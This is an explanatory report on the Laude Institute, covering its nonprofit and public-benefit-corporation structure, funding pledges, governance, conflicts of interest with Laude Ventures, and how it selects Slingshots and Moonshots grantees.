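# The Laude Institute: who runs it, who oversees it and how it decides what to fund

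## What is the Laude Institute, legally, and where does its money come from?

The Laude Institute is a US organisation that gives grants and practical help to computer science researchers, most of them working on artificial intelligence. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, launched it on 23 June 2025. Its stated aim is to get research out of the laboratory and into use, and to steer the field towards what Konwinski called "more beneficial outcomes" (*The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, 2025). Its two main programmes are Slingshots and Moonshots. Slingshots offers fast grants and hands-on support to researchers turning new work into start-ups or open-source software. Moonshots is a competition in which teams win seed grants of $250,000 and then compete for a research lab costing about $10 million.

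How much an outsider can learn about a funder depends a good deal on its legal form, and the institute has two.

### A nonprofit with a company attached

Konwinski's launch post described the institute as "a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation operating arm". Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) gave much the same description that November, as did a conference profile for Shaw and Marten's talk *Everything Is a Rollout* (2026). Both probably took the description from the institute.

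A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may run a surplus but cannot pay it out to the people who control it. Its directors have legal duties to the organisation and its purpose, and the state attorney general can take them to court if they neglect them. Most US grant-making nonprofits are also tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversees these charities too, and most of them file a public annual return, Form 990 or a variant of it.

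A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, whose charter commits its directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where many PBCs incorporate, directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct. But shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders with a large enough stake (2% of the shares, in an unlisted company) can sue over how the directors balance these interests. The company must give its shareholders a statement every two years on how it has pursued the public benefit, but Delaware doesn't require it to show that statement to anyone else. California's version, the benefit corporation, must post a yearly report on its website.

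Konwinski gave two practical reasons for having the company: it lets the institute move quickly and pay competitively for talent. A charity may pay high salaries, but it must keep them reasonable and publish what its directors, officers and best-paid staff earn. A company has no such duty and can also offer shares. The benefit to speed is less obvious, since nonprofit law doesn't stop a charity from making a grant within a week. It is more plausible if the nonprofit is a private foundation, because a foundation must get IRS approval of its procedures before it gives research grants to individuals, and must do extra monitoring when it funds an organization that is not a charity.

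### What applicants agree to

Under the Laude Institute's *Terms of service* (2025), grant applicants make their agreement with the company, Laude Research Institute PBC. Under the Laude Institute's *Privacy policy* (2025), the same company collects data on applicants' papers, code repositories, degrees, awards and past jobs, plus any personal information in the application. The terms carry an effective date of 1 January 2025, almost six months before the public launch.

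The company can change the terms at any time without notice, and end them for any reason or none. It can transfer the agreement to anyone, but an applicant needs its written consent to do the same. The terms cap the company's total liability at $20, and the cap explicitly covers grant applications. Disputes go to a single private arbitrator, with no jury and no class actions, though the company may still ask a court for an injunction if a user breaks its rules on conduct or content.

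Applicants keep ownership of what they submit. The company takes a permanent licence to use it, but only to run its services and improve them internally. Any other use needs the applicant's written permission. If a buyer acquires the company or its assets, the buyer may also receive applicants' personal data.

Most of these terms are ordinary website boilerplate, not a grant policy. But they name the company and allow it to transfer the agreement to someone else. The name shows that the PBC, not the nonprofit, receives applications. The terms cover only the use of the websites, so they don't show who pays the grants. The nonprofit may hold the money while the company does the work, or the company may do both.

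### Ownership and tax status

The phrase "operating arm" has no legal meaning, though it suggests that the nonprofit owns the company. If the nonprofit holds all the shares, it elects the company's directors and any profit goes to it. If Konwinski, the staff or outside investors hold some, they have a claim on profits and perhaps a vote. Konwinski names a single board in the launch post but doesn't say whether it governs the nonprofit, the company or both.

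Konwinski's launch post does not promise that the institute's structure will keep any financial upside "locked into research", although McKay's *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* attributed that idea to the post. This matters because there could be some upside. Slingshots supports work on its way to becoming start-ups, and in its recruitment notes the Laude Institute refers to its "grant or investing teams". Konwinski also founded a separate venture capital firm, Laude Ventures, in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, launches $100M research institute* (2025) called the firm "a kind of sister organization". The launch post does not mention it.

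Several basic facts are missing from the institute's launch post, about page, terms of service and privacy policy:

- the nonprofit's exact legal name
- the state in which each entity is incorporated
- the nonprofit's tax status
- the owners of the PBC's shares

The institute invites "technologists" to make gifts by email, but does not give the tax number or exemption status that a US donor would normally want before claiming a deduction. Web searches also turn up no Form 990 for it, though that is weak evidence of anything. A nonprofit that began work in 2025 and keeps calendar-year accounts could, with the usual extension, have filed its first return as late as mid-November 2026, and returns take time to appear online. Some nonprofits also operate under an existing charity instead of holding their own exemption.

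A quick search of public records may answer these questions. The IRS publishes a list of exempt organisations that gives each one's name, the date of its exemption ruling, its charity type and whether gifts to it are deductible. California's Secretary of State keeps a free register that shows where companies doing business in the state are incorporated. An exempt nonprofit must also give its exemption application and last three returns to anyone who asks. A private company's shareholders are harder to identify, because no US register lists them. But if the nonprofit owns the PBC, its Form 990 should list the company as a related organisation and state the size of the nonprofit's stake.

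A return would also show whether insiders do business with the institute. For example, ProPublica's page *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation* shows that this unrelated research nonprofit's June 2025 filing has a flag for conflict-of-interest transactions, which cover loans, grants and business deals with interested parties.

Tax status matters most for conflicts of interest, because US law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations and applies quite different rules to each. "Insiders" here means directors, senior managers, major donors, their families and companies they control, though the exact definition differs between the two types.

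| | Public charity | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source of money | Many donors, or government | One person, family or company |
| Donors' names | The IRS removes them from the public copy of the return | Public |
| Deals with insiders | Lawful at a fair price; an insider who receives more than fair value owes a 25% tax on the excess | The law bars nearly all of them, even at a fair price, apart from reasonable pay for necessary work; the insider owes a 10% tax for each year |
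| Owning a company | No special limit | In general no more than 20% of the voting shares, counting those that insiders hold, unless the business itself serves the charitable purpose |

The Laude Institute's nonprofit could be either a private foundation or a public charity. Dependence on one rich founder suggests a private foundation, because the ordinary test for a public charity requires an organisation to draw at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and one person's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. But a new organisation can be a public charity for its first five years if it is expected to pass the test.

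Even the stricter rules would do little about some conflicts of interest. If a professor helps choose the winners and a grant goes to that professor's university, the recipient is the university, and an outside adviser with no seat on the board is probably not an insider legally. The safeguard would have to come from the institute's own recusal policy, which sets out when people must withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest.

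### The $100 million pledge and other donors

The institute names only one donor, Konwinski. He wrote in the launch post that he had "committed $100 million to get it off the ground", and the institute calls the sum a pledge on its about page. Reporters made the commitment sound more final. SiliconANGLE described the money as "his own cash", and Semafor wrote that he had decided to put $100 million of his money into the institute.

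A pledge is a promise to pay, often over years, not money already received. Konwinski did not say in the launch post how fast he would pay, whether he would give cash or shares, or which of the two entities would receive the money. An exempt nonprofit reports gifts as income in its public return, but money given directly to a private company need not appear in any public document, and the giver may receive shares in exchange.

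The institute's announced commitments fit comfortably within $100 million. The first Moonshots round cost $4.1 million. The Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) lists eight seed grants of $250,000, four runner-up grants of $200,000 and thirteen honourable mentions of $100,000. SiliconANGLE reported a further $3 million a year for five years, $15 million in total, to a new AI Systems Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. On its Moonshots page in May 2026, the Laude Institute promised to fund at least one $10 million lab in full. These commitments total about $29 million, before Slingshots grants, salaries and running costs.

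When the Laude Institute opened the competition, it planned to fund one to four research centres by the end of 2026, according to its *Moonshots* page. By the following May it had guaranteed funding for only one and was looking for other funders for more. Teams that don't get a centre are due to pitch to outside philanthropists at the end of the year.

The institute has disclosed very little about its other donors. Konwinski wrote of "a growing community of technologists", and the about page lists "individual technologists", both without names or amounts. If the nonprofit is a public charity, it may legally keep its donors' names private, and the PBC does not have to publish the names of its backers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any of these donors works for, or owns part of, a company with an interest in the research.

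### The National Science Foundation award

There may also be public money. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency for basic research, is putting $17.25 million into Moonshots. The post links the figure to an NSF project entry for a "Laude Institute Moonshots Initiative". Its author, Joe Bak-Coleman, has published on how industry can bias technology research and openly criticises the programme and the administration's science policy.

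The link makes the report more credible, but some of the post's arithmetic is less reliable. Bak-Coleman compares a total of about $44 million for Moonshots with $95 million in NSF spending for the year and concludes that the programme "nearly outspends" the agency. But $44 million is less than half of $95 million, and the article behind the $95 million figure covers only social science funding. The $44 million also matches the sum of four $10 million labs and the $4.1 million in first-round grants, but in May the institute had promised one lab.

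The institute did not mention NSF on its Moonshots page that month. Dave Patterson, the computer scientist who leads the programme, wrote there that federal funding was "constrained" and described a model built on philanthropic capital. The award may have come later, but it may equally have been under discussion already, or the institute may have left it out.

Bak-Coleman does not identify which legal entity received the award, when it began or what conditions came with it. NSF's own record should include these details. The public can search the agency's awards since 1989 by recipient, programme and date, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*. The record for an unrelated project at Rice University, for example, gives the start date, the responsible NSF officer and the type of award. Web searches do not bring up the matching entry for Laude, so the recipient, date and terms remain unconfirmed.

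Whether the nonprofit or the company receives the award would affect both oversight and tax status. A nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have its use of that money audited, and the report is normally public. This requirement does not automatically apply to for-profit companies, so an award to Laude Research Institute PBC could go without such an audit. An award to the nonprofit would also help it qualify as a public charity, since government grants count in full as public support. If $17.25 million from NSF and the whole $100 million from Konwinski arrived within the same five years, and no one else contributed, public support would be about 17% of the total. That is below a third but above the 10% minimum for the IRS to consider other factors and possibly still accept an organisation as a public charity.

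Federal rules require whichever entity holds the award to disclose potential conflicts of interest to the agency in writing. It must also report grants of $30,000 or more that it passes on to others, and those reports go into a public spending database. If NSF money pays for a Moonshots lab, the database should name the university that hosts it.

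## Who runs the institute, and who oversees and advises them?

Andy Konwinski founded the Laude Institute, is its only named donor and speaks for it in public. A small staff works with the researchers it funds, a board oversees it, and 20 research advisers offer their opinions. Konwinski knew many of these people long before 2025, from the University of California, Berkeley, from Databricks or from his venture capital firm, Laude Ventures.

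### Andy Konwinski

Konwinski studied computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and began a PhD at Berkeley in 2007. In his first year, he and a fellow student, Matei Zaharia, worked on speeding up Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets across many computers. That work led to Apache Spark, a faster system that Konwinski helped create. He also co-created Mesos, which divides a cluster of machines among different programs. He wrote on the Laude Institute's Moonshots page that he did his PhD in one of David Patterson's labs. His formal supervisor was a different Berkeley professor, Randy Katz. Patterson now chairs the institute's board.

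In 2013 Konwinski, Zaharia and five others founded Databricks to build a business on Spark. According to Konwinski's personal website, he was vice president for AI products there, started the company's annual conference and built its training and consulting arms. He stepped back from daily operations in 2019 and began investing in start-ups, including Perplexity, which he co-founded in 2022. His website and a June 2025 biography for a University of Washington talk, Patterson and Konwinski's *Shaping AI for the Public Good via the Berkeley Lab Model* (2025), list him as Perplexity's president. A more recent speaker profile, HumanX's *Andy Konwinski*, lists him only as a co-founder. He may have given up the presidency, or the profile may have left it out.

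Databricks and Perplexity made Konwinski rich. Bloomberg Law's *Shunned Jehovah’s Witness Becomes a Billionaire AI Evangelist* (2025) reports valuations of over $100 billion for Databricks and about $20 billion for Perplexity. He still has reasons to care how both companies do, which is relevant when the institute funds work on data systems or AI search.

The Moonshots page gives Konwinski's current title at the institute as founder. HumanX lists him as "co-founder", which fits the launch post, where he shares the credit with four colleagues. Neither page calls him chief executive, president or executive director, or names anyone else in such a job. But he does more than give money. He toured eight universities with Patterson in spring 2025 to recruit Moonshots applicants, explained the institute's aims in 2026 on a podcast, Heath's *The billionaire paying AI researchers to stay out of Big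 Tech*, and is credited on several of the institute's software projects.

### Laude Ventures

Laude Ventures is a venture capital firm that invests in very young start-ups, mostly ones founded by researchers. Konwinski founded it in 2024 with Pete Sonsini and Andrew Krioukov. Venture firms raise money from limited partners, who share in the profits but don't choose the investments. General partners choose the investments and normally take a share of the profits (often a fifth) on top of a management fee. *VC Laude Ventures*, a page in the investor directory Massinvestor, lists Konwinski and Sonsini as general partners and Krioukov as a partner.

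The firm grew out of CS Grad Ventures, a small fund that Konwinski and Krioukov ran with money from computer science professors and PhDs. One of that fund's investors introduced Konwinski to Aravind Srinivas, with whom he started Perplexity. The firm's fund is worth $150 million, according to the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Andy Konwinski ’07*. When Konwinski announced the firm in *Laude Ventures* (2024), he said that its limited partners included over 50 leading computer scientists and that one in three had founded a company worth at least $1 billion. He named two of them, Patterson and Jeff Dean of Google, and six months later introduced both as board members of the institute.

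The legal relationship between the firm and the institute is unclear. SiliconANGLE used the phrase "sister organization", which has no legal meaning. According to a copy of a TechCrunch report, *Databricks, Perplexity co-founder pledges $100M on new fund for AI researchers* (Bort, 2025), Konwinski's "personal company, Laude" was forming the institute. "Laude" here could mean the venture firm, Laude Research Institute PBC or some other company. The institute's terms of service do not mention Laude Ventures.

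The two organisations share a name, a founder and several people. They also look for much the same thing, since Slingshots backs researchers who may be about to start a company and Laude Ventures buys shares in companies that researchers have just started. An institute employee who helps a team build its software will learn early whether the work is good, which is valuable information for an investor.

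The Laude Institute's terms of service limit how it can use submissions, so it would seem to need an applicant's written permission to pass an application to the venture firm to help it choose investments. But the limits cover material submitted through the websites, not what staff learn while working with a team. The institute may well have an internal policy on that, or rules against sharing information between its staff and the venture firm's, but the terms include neither.

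The overlap may attract researchers, since a small grant could lead to an introduction to investors. It also gives the institute an incentive to favour projects that could become profitable companies over equally useful ones that could not.

### The staff

In the launch post, Konwinski credits Chris Rytting, K. Tighe, Justin Fiedler and Lindsey Gregory with co-founding the institute. He praises their "rare functional expertise" but doesn't give their job titles.

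Rytting is an AI researcher who works on evaluating language models, according to Bak-Coleman, and he sat on the committee that chose the first Moonshots winners. Fiedler graduated from Wisconsin in 2007, the same year as Konwinski, and the Wisconsin Alumni Association describes him as Konwinski's longtime friend and one of his closest collaborators. On its home page, the Laude Institute credits both men on two early projects. Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The other project is a $1 million prize for an AI system that can resolve 90% of the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub, the main site for sharing software.

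SiliconANGLE described all four co-founders as prominent AI researchers, which is probably too broad. Tighe and Gregory are not credited on either project. They may do other work, since the institute also recruits for operations, communications and funding.

Alex Shaw was the founding "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to both engineers and researchers. At the institute, people with this title join outside research teams and write code with them. Shaw worked on Terminal-Bench with researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, and then on Harbor, a framework that lets developers define tasks to test AI agents and run many of these tests. The Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // TWO* (2026) credits Harbor to Shaw, Ryan Marten, Konwinski and Ludwig Schmidt, a Stanford researcher and adviser to the institute. So the institute does its own research as well as funding other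 people's. Konwinski did not name Marten at launch, but Marten appeared with Shaw for the institute at a 2026 engineering conference.

Braden Hancock became a research partner at both the institute and Laude Ventures in July 2025, which makes him the clearest case of one person working for both. He also helped choose the Moonshots winners. He co-founded Snorkel AI, which helps businesses label the data they use to train AI, and before that spent four years working on data labeling with Stanford's AI lab, Facebook and Google, according to Snorkel AI's *Braden Hancock*.

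Konwinski's two "founding advisors" are his partners in the venture firm:

- **Pete Sonsini** spent nearly two decades at the venture capital firm NEA, where he led early investments in Databricks, Perplexity and Anyscale, an AI infrastructure company. He sat on all three boards in April 2025, according to a University of Illinois event notice.
- **Andrew Krioukov** is another Wisconsin graduate, and studied distributed systems as a PhD candidate at Berkeley. He ran the workplace software company Comfy, which Siemens bought in 2018, and then co-founded the data security company Antimatter, according to VCDir's *Andrew Krioukov*. He and Konwinski both teach in a Berkeley seminar that helps PhD students turn research into start-ups.

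The institute is small, with 11 employees according to *Laude Institute*, an undated listing on the job board Built In LA. Apart from the board and advisers, Konwinski's launch post named six people: himself, the four co-founders and Shaw.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has left. Bak-Coleman still listed Konwinski, Rytting and Hancock under Laude in November 2026, but he was describing a committee chosen a year earlier. Shaw and Marten had the same affiliation at their 2026 talk, though the organisers warn that such details may be out of date. Tighe, Fiedler and Gregory appear in the same conference profile only as co-founders, which they would still be if they had left. The institute's grant announcements of February and April 2026 don't mention any departures, but announcements of this kind rarely include them.

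### The board

Konwinski named three board members at the launch: David Patterson, Jeff Dean and Joelle Pineau.

Patterson's research helped establish RISC, an approach to chip design that uses a small set of simple instructions and is now used in nearly every phone, and RAID, a way of spreading data over several disks so that it survives if one breaks. He shared the 2017 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with John Hennessy. He is a professor emeritus at Berkeley and an engineer at Google, where he still worked in November 2026, according to Bak-Coleman.

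Patterson probably still chairs the board. The conference profile for Shaw and Marten's 2026 talk describes him in the present tense as the board's chair, though he signed the Moonshots announcement of April 2026 as "Founding Board Chair", a title that could also refer to a former chair.

Dean is a chief scientist at Google and now works in its AI division, Google DeepMind. He co-created MapReduce, the Google system that Hadoop imitated, and co-founded the Google Brain research team. Pineau is a professor at McGill University in Montreal who led Meta's AI research laboratory, and she is known for pushing AI researchers to make their results reproducible. She left Meta at the end of May 2025, though some launch reports still called her its vice president of AI research. That August she became chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses.

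These are strong qualifications for judging research, but they are less reassuring as a check on the founder, because Patterson and Dean are close to him. Both had money in Laude Ventures, and both worked with him on *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), the paper that led to Moonshots. If the board had to decide whether the institute should share information with the venture firm, at least two of its members would have a personal interest in the decision. Konwinski did not disclose the size of any stake, and Patterson's and Dean's may be trivial next to their other wealth. He named them only as examples of investors, so Pineau may be one too.

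Patterson also leads Moonshots, a programme that his own board oversees. He chaired its selection committee, and Dean and Konwinski sat on it. Pineau is the only named board member who was not on the committee, so only she could review its choices without having helped make them.

#### Is Konwinski on the board?

Some press reports differ from the launch post on who sits on the board. Bort counted Konwinski as a fourth member, as did Gülen (2025) in *Co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity launches $100M AI research institute*. SiliconANGLE and Konwinski himself named only the other three.

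Konwinski probably has a seat, as founders and main donors usually do, but the institute has not confirmed it on its launch, about or Moonshots pages. The two reports that include him should not count as independent evidence, because Gülen's appeared a day after Bort's and follows it closely. The launch post is weak evidence that he is not a member, since he wrote there that he was honoured to work with the three and would not have listed himself. SiliconANGLE's wording also did not rule out other members.

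A Form 990 would answer the question for the nonprofit, because every Form 990 lists the directors. The California Secretary of State's register might show his title. Corporations that do business in the state must file a statement naming their chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer, and Laude Research Institute PBC has an address in San Francisco.

#### What can the board do?

Konwinski wrote that the board members "guide" the institute. The launch post, about page and terms of service contain no bylaws, term lengths, meeting schedule or rule for removing a director or the founder.

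Under default legal rules, a nonprofit's board normally makes the final decisions. It approves the budget, appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and fills its own vacancies. If the institute works this way and each director has one vote, the three named members could overrule Konwinski even if he holds a fourth seat.

But a founder can arrange to keep control of the board. A nonprofit's bylaws may give a "member", who can be a single person, the right to appoint and remove directors. Shareholders have a similar right in a company. If Konwinski is the nonprofit's sole member, or owns most of the PBC's voting shares, he could replace a board that was about to dismiss him. A board that fell out with him might also have to fight for any part of his $100 million pledge that he had not yet paid.

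Some of this would be in a Form 990. On the full version, a nonprofit reports how many directors have a vote, how many of them are independent, whether members or shareholders can elect directors, whether the board keeps minutes and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. If the nonprofit is a private foundation, it will file a different form, which lists the directors but includes much less about how they govern.

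### The research advisers

A director of a nonprofit has a vote and a legal duty to pay attention and put the organisation's interests first. The title of adviser carries neither. The institute can ignore its advisers, drop them or never consult them. Konwinski did not set out their duties, pay or terms in the launch post, so the list shows who was willing to be named as an adviser in June 2025, but little about how often the institute asks for their views.

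The table groups the 20 by their main tie, with affiliations from around the time of the launch.

| Main tie | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Databricks co-founders | Ali Ghodsi, Ion Stoica, Reynold Xin, Matei Zaharia |
| Perplexity co-founder | Denis Yarats |
| Berkeley | Jennifer Chayes, Trevor Darrell, Alex Dimakis |
| Stanford | Yejin Choi, John Hennessy, Sanmi Koyejo, Ludwig Schmidt |
| Other universities | Jake Abernethy (Georgia Tech), Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau (Wisconsin–Madison), Georgia Gkioxari (Caltech), Brighten Godfrey (Illinois), Kurtis Heimerl (Washington), Ameet Talwalkar (Carnegie Mellon) |
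| Industry research | Jon Barron (Google DeepMind) |
| Policy | Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) |

Konwinski built companies with five of the advisers. Ghodsi runs Databricks, and he, Stoica and Zaharia also hold posts at Berkeley. Counting these three, half of the advisers come from Berkeley or Stanford. Arpaci-Dusseau taught Konwinski as an undergraduate and still mentors him. Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has written textbooks with Patterson.

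Several more of the connections come from the paper *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. Six of its nine authors now have a role at the institute. Konwinski is the founder, Patterson and Dean are on the board, and Cuéllar, Hennessy and Koyejo are advisers.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is the only adviser whose main field is law or policy. Nearly all the others are computer scientists. This mix of expertise suits Slingshots, which mostly supports software and AI research, better than Moonshots, whose labs cover healthcare, civic discourse and worker retraining. The institute brought in outside specialists, including economists and medical researchers, for the Moonshots selection committee.

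Choi, Cuéllar, Hennessy and Talwalkar also sat on that committee, where they helped decide who got money, a power they don't have as advisers.

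## How does the institute decide what to fund?

The institute makes three kinds of grant. The committee that chose the Moonshots winners handles only Moonshots, and staff run Slingshots. The institute apparently made its largest known grant, for a new lab at Berkeley, without an open call.

### Slingshots

Researchers can ask for Slingshots support at any time. The form on the Laude Institute's *Slingshots* page has a single question, "What would help you ship your research?", and a box for uploading a document. The only advice to applicants is that more detail is better.

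Depending on the answer, the institute may give cash or computing time, lend an engineer to write code with the team, or advise on turning a prototype into something other people will use. The Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025) describes this help as "no-strings-attached", except that recipients must pledge to release their work as an open-source project, a start-up or some other product. When the institute announced its second batch in February 2026, it gave open-source release as the only requirement. The rule may have changed, or staff may have worded it loosely in one of the announcements.

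Braden Hancock leads the programme while also working for Laude Ventures. Chris Rytting, the rest of the staff and the research advisers help him. The two announcements contain nothing about who gives final approval, whether the board sees large grants or what counts in an applicant's favour.

The institute promises to send resources "immediately after selection", but gives no figure for how long selection takes. Public announcements come later. The institute had been supporting the second batch of teams for several months before it introduced them.

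The first two batches contained 29 projects, 15 in November 2025 and 14 in February 2026. Most of them build or test AI agents, or measure what AI models can do. The institute names the researchers and usually their universities, but doesn't disclose the size of any grant or how many applicants it turned down. Sixteen of the 29 projects list Stanford or Berkeley. Both are among the strongest universities in the field, so that share could come from a fair contest. It could also come from a habit of funding people the staff already know, and figures on who applied would help show which explanation is right.

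### Terminal-Bench

The institute's favourite example of a Slingshot is its first, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work by typing commands. Mike Merrill of Stanford and Alex Shaw of the institute led the work, and Ludwig Schmidt and Konwinski advised them. The team took 126 days to turn the idea into what the institute calls an industry standard. Konwinski wrote that the benchmark came out in May 2025 and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited it days later when he launched the Claude 4 models.

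That was fast for a project with 22 authors, and Amodei's mention shows that a leading AI company took it seriously at once. But Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to how an ordinary applicant will fare. Counting back 126 days from May puts the start in about January 2025, five months before the institute opened to the public, so the team probably never went through today's application process. At least four people on the Laude Institute's author list (Shaw, Rytting, Justin Fiedler and Konwinski) worked at the institute. The 126 days are also the time the team took to build the benchmark, so they don't show how long a grant takes to approve.

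### The Berkeley grant

On launch day Konwinski also announced an "inaugural flagship grant" to the AI Systems Lab at Berkeley. He presented it separately from Slingshots and Moonshots, as support for "foundational work that advances computing itself". The grant totals $15 million, based on the yearly amount that SiliconANGLE (2025) and McKay both reported. That is 50% more than a Moonshots lab receives and more than three times the cost of the first Moonshots round. According to SiliconANGLE, the lab should open in 2027.

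Konwinski's launch post does not mention a call for proposals, rival bids, reviewers or criteria. The institute could hardly have held a public competition, since it announced the grant on the day it introduced itself. Its home page has application links for Slingshots and Moonshots but none for flagship grants. Most likely Konwinski, perhaps with the board, picked the lab directly, as private donors to universities often do.

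The lab's leaders include Joey Gonzalez, Raluca Ada Popa, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia. Stoica and Zaharia co-founded Databricks with Konwinski and advise the institute. There is a good case for funding this group on merit, since Berkeley has run a series of roughly five-year computer systems labs, one of which produced Spark. Konwinski wrote that the institute's money is "anchoring" the new lab, so he probably expected other sponsors to join. Still, there is no public sign that the institute compared the lab with any alternative before committing $15 million.

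### Where the Moonshots model comes from

Moonshots is much better documented. It grew out of *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a paper that Patterson and Konwinski began in early 2024 and published with seven co-authors that December. The paper covers subjects including employment, education, healthcare, civic discourse, entertainment and national security. The institute chose four themes for the competition: speeding up science, frontline healthcare, civic discourse and workforce reskilling.

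The design follows Patterson's labs at Berkeley. He wrote on the institute's Moonshots page that RISC came from a small team with a hard deadline and a mandate to build something that worked. He says RAID, Spark and the open chip design RISC-V followed the same pattern. Researchers from different fields worked together and built systems as well as writing papers, and each lab had a fixed closing date. Patterson thinks that a closing date creates urgency and that labs without one tend to drift. He also thinks such labs are getting harder to set up, because federal money is tight and private AI labs are luring the best researchers into closed work.

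Patterson estimates that his labs produced over a trillion dollars of economic value from $100 million of public investment. The labs clearly succeeded, but it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the deadlines and how much from Patterson's judgement, Berkeley's students or good timing. A comparison with other time-limited labs, including those that achieved little before closing, would better show how much the deadlines matter. The model may also suit chips and software better than healthcare or civic discourse. A team can build a health app in five years, but may need more time to show that it helps patients live longer.

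### Rules and timetable

The institute issued its call for proposals on 18 June 2025 at its Ship Your Research Summit, a one-day meeting of 70 AI researchers in San Francisco. Each team needed a lead researcher with a permanent faculty post in a computer science programme in the US or Canada, plus two to four co-leads. Teams also needed a "track record of impact", such as awards, open-source software, start-ups or publications. The proposal was four pages long.

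These rules narrowed the pool of applicants. A doctor or an economist could join a team but could lead one only with a post in computer science, and researchers early in their careers had less of a track record. The institute may have applied the limit on team size less strictly. It lists six people on each of the UCLA and Cornell teams, one more than the rules allowed, though some of them may not be formal co-leads.

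Patterson and Konwinski went through the evaluation criteria at an online meeting on 15 October, according to the Laude Institute's timeline. Teams sent in one- or two-page abstracts by 25 October and full proposals by 25 November. The institute used the abstracts to estimate the workload and assign reviewers. It announced the winners on 15 April 2026, ten months after the call and almost five months after the final deadline. For comparison, NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months.

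The institute reports 125 proposals from more than 600 researchers at 47 institutions. Its timeline also lists 120 final applications, with no explanation of the difference.

The results announcement contains no scores and doesn't repeat the criteria. The institute publishes an "Impact Profile" for each recipient, which may indicate what the institute values. Each profile is meant to record what a researcher created and what that made possible for others, rather than just count citations. Patterson and Konwinski present the profiles as an experiment and don't say whether the committee used them.

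#### An accelerator for science?

Bak-Coleman thinks the competition resembles a start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies a little money and a few months before they pitch to investors at a "Demo Day". Moonshots has a Demo Day too. The comparison is fair, but the format has the clear advantage of reducing unpaid work on applications. Bak-Coleman points out that applicants for a grant can together spend more research time applying than the grant pays for. Moonshots asked most teams for only four pages, and paid the eight winners to write the detailed plan.

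The drawback is that six months favours teams that already have something working. The Harvard and MIT team is extending an existing platform for public deliberation, the Berkeley health team already had open-source software to build on, and the University of Chicago team had sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. That may be good for results, but it doesn't fit well with the word "moonshot".

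Bak-Coleman also objects to the choice of themes. He argues that the workforce reskilling theme assumes AI will replace workers, and that research on reskilling suits AI companies. He calls this "industrial selection", meaning that a company doesn't need to corrupt scientists if it can pick the ones whose interests already match its own. The institute did set the themes almost four months before it announced the committee, so the reviewers could not have replaced reskilling with, say, workers' bargaining power. But the theme allowed other questions. One of the two winning teams plans to measure how AI is changing more than 20 types of job, and to test tools that help workers instead of displacing them.

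### The selection committee

The institute announced the committee on 8 October 2025, with Patterson as chair. The table groups the committee's 27 members by their main field or employer, mostly following Bak-Coleman's descriptions.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Laude Institute | David Patterson (also Google), Andy Konwinski, Braden Hancock, Chris Rytting |
| Technology companies | Jeff Dean (Google), John Hennessy (Alphabet), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), John Jumper (Google DeepMind), Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face) |
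| Academic computer science | Michiel Bakker (MIT, also Google DeepMind), Yejin Choi (Stanford), Hanna Hajishirzi (Washington), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon), Ameet Talwalkar (Carnegie Mellon), Diyi Yang (Stanford) |
| Medicine and biology | Isaac Kohane (Harvard), Sylvia Plevritis (Stanford), Adam Yala (Berkeley and UCSF), James Zou (Stanford) |
| Economics and business | David Autor (MIT), Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford), Ethan Mollick (Wharton) |
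| Social science and AI governance | Chris Bail (Duke), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), David Rand (Cornell) |
| Policy | Tino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment), Tom Kalil (former White House adviser) |

Patterson wrote that he had never served on a committee like it in fifty years of research. Its members are distinguished and include experts on all four themes. Jumper, for example, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

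The committee is less independent of the institute than its size suggests. Besides the four members whom Bak-Coleman lists under Laude, it includes four of the research advisers and Dean, another board member, which makes nine of the 27. The other 18 could outvote them if everyone had an equal vote, but the institute doesn't explain on its Moonshots page how the committee voted or how many members read each proposal. Five members work for Google or DeepMind or chair their parent company. Several members were also on teams that won money.

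### The first-round awards

The institute had planned to give two grants of $250,000 in each theme. The eight winning projects were:

- **Science:** an AI system that proves and discovers mathematics (UCLA), and weather forecasts for developing countries (Chicago)
- **Healthcare:** a computer model of a developing embryo (Stanford), and software that combines medical records with data from wearable sensors (Berkeley and UCSF)
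- **Workforce reskilling:** a study of how AI is changing jobs (Stanford), and an AI teacher of physical skills such as drone repair (Carnegie Mellon)
- **Civic discourse:** online deliberation for millions of citizens (Harvard and MIT), and AI tools for more trustworthy online discussion (Cornell)

Another 17 teams received smaller grants.

| Award | Teams | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed grant | 8 | $250,000 | $2.0 million |
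| Runner-up | 4 | $200,000 | $0.8 million |
| Honourable mention | 13 | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| **All awards** | **25** | | **$4.1 million** |

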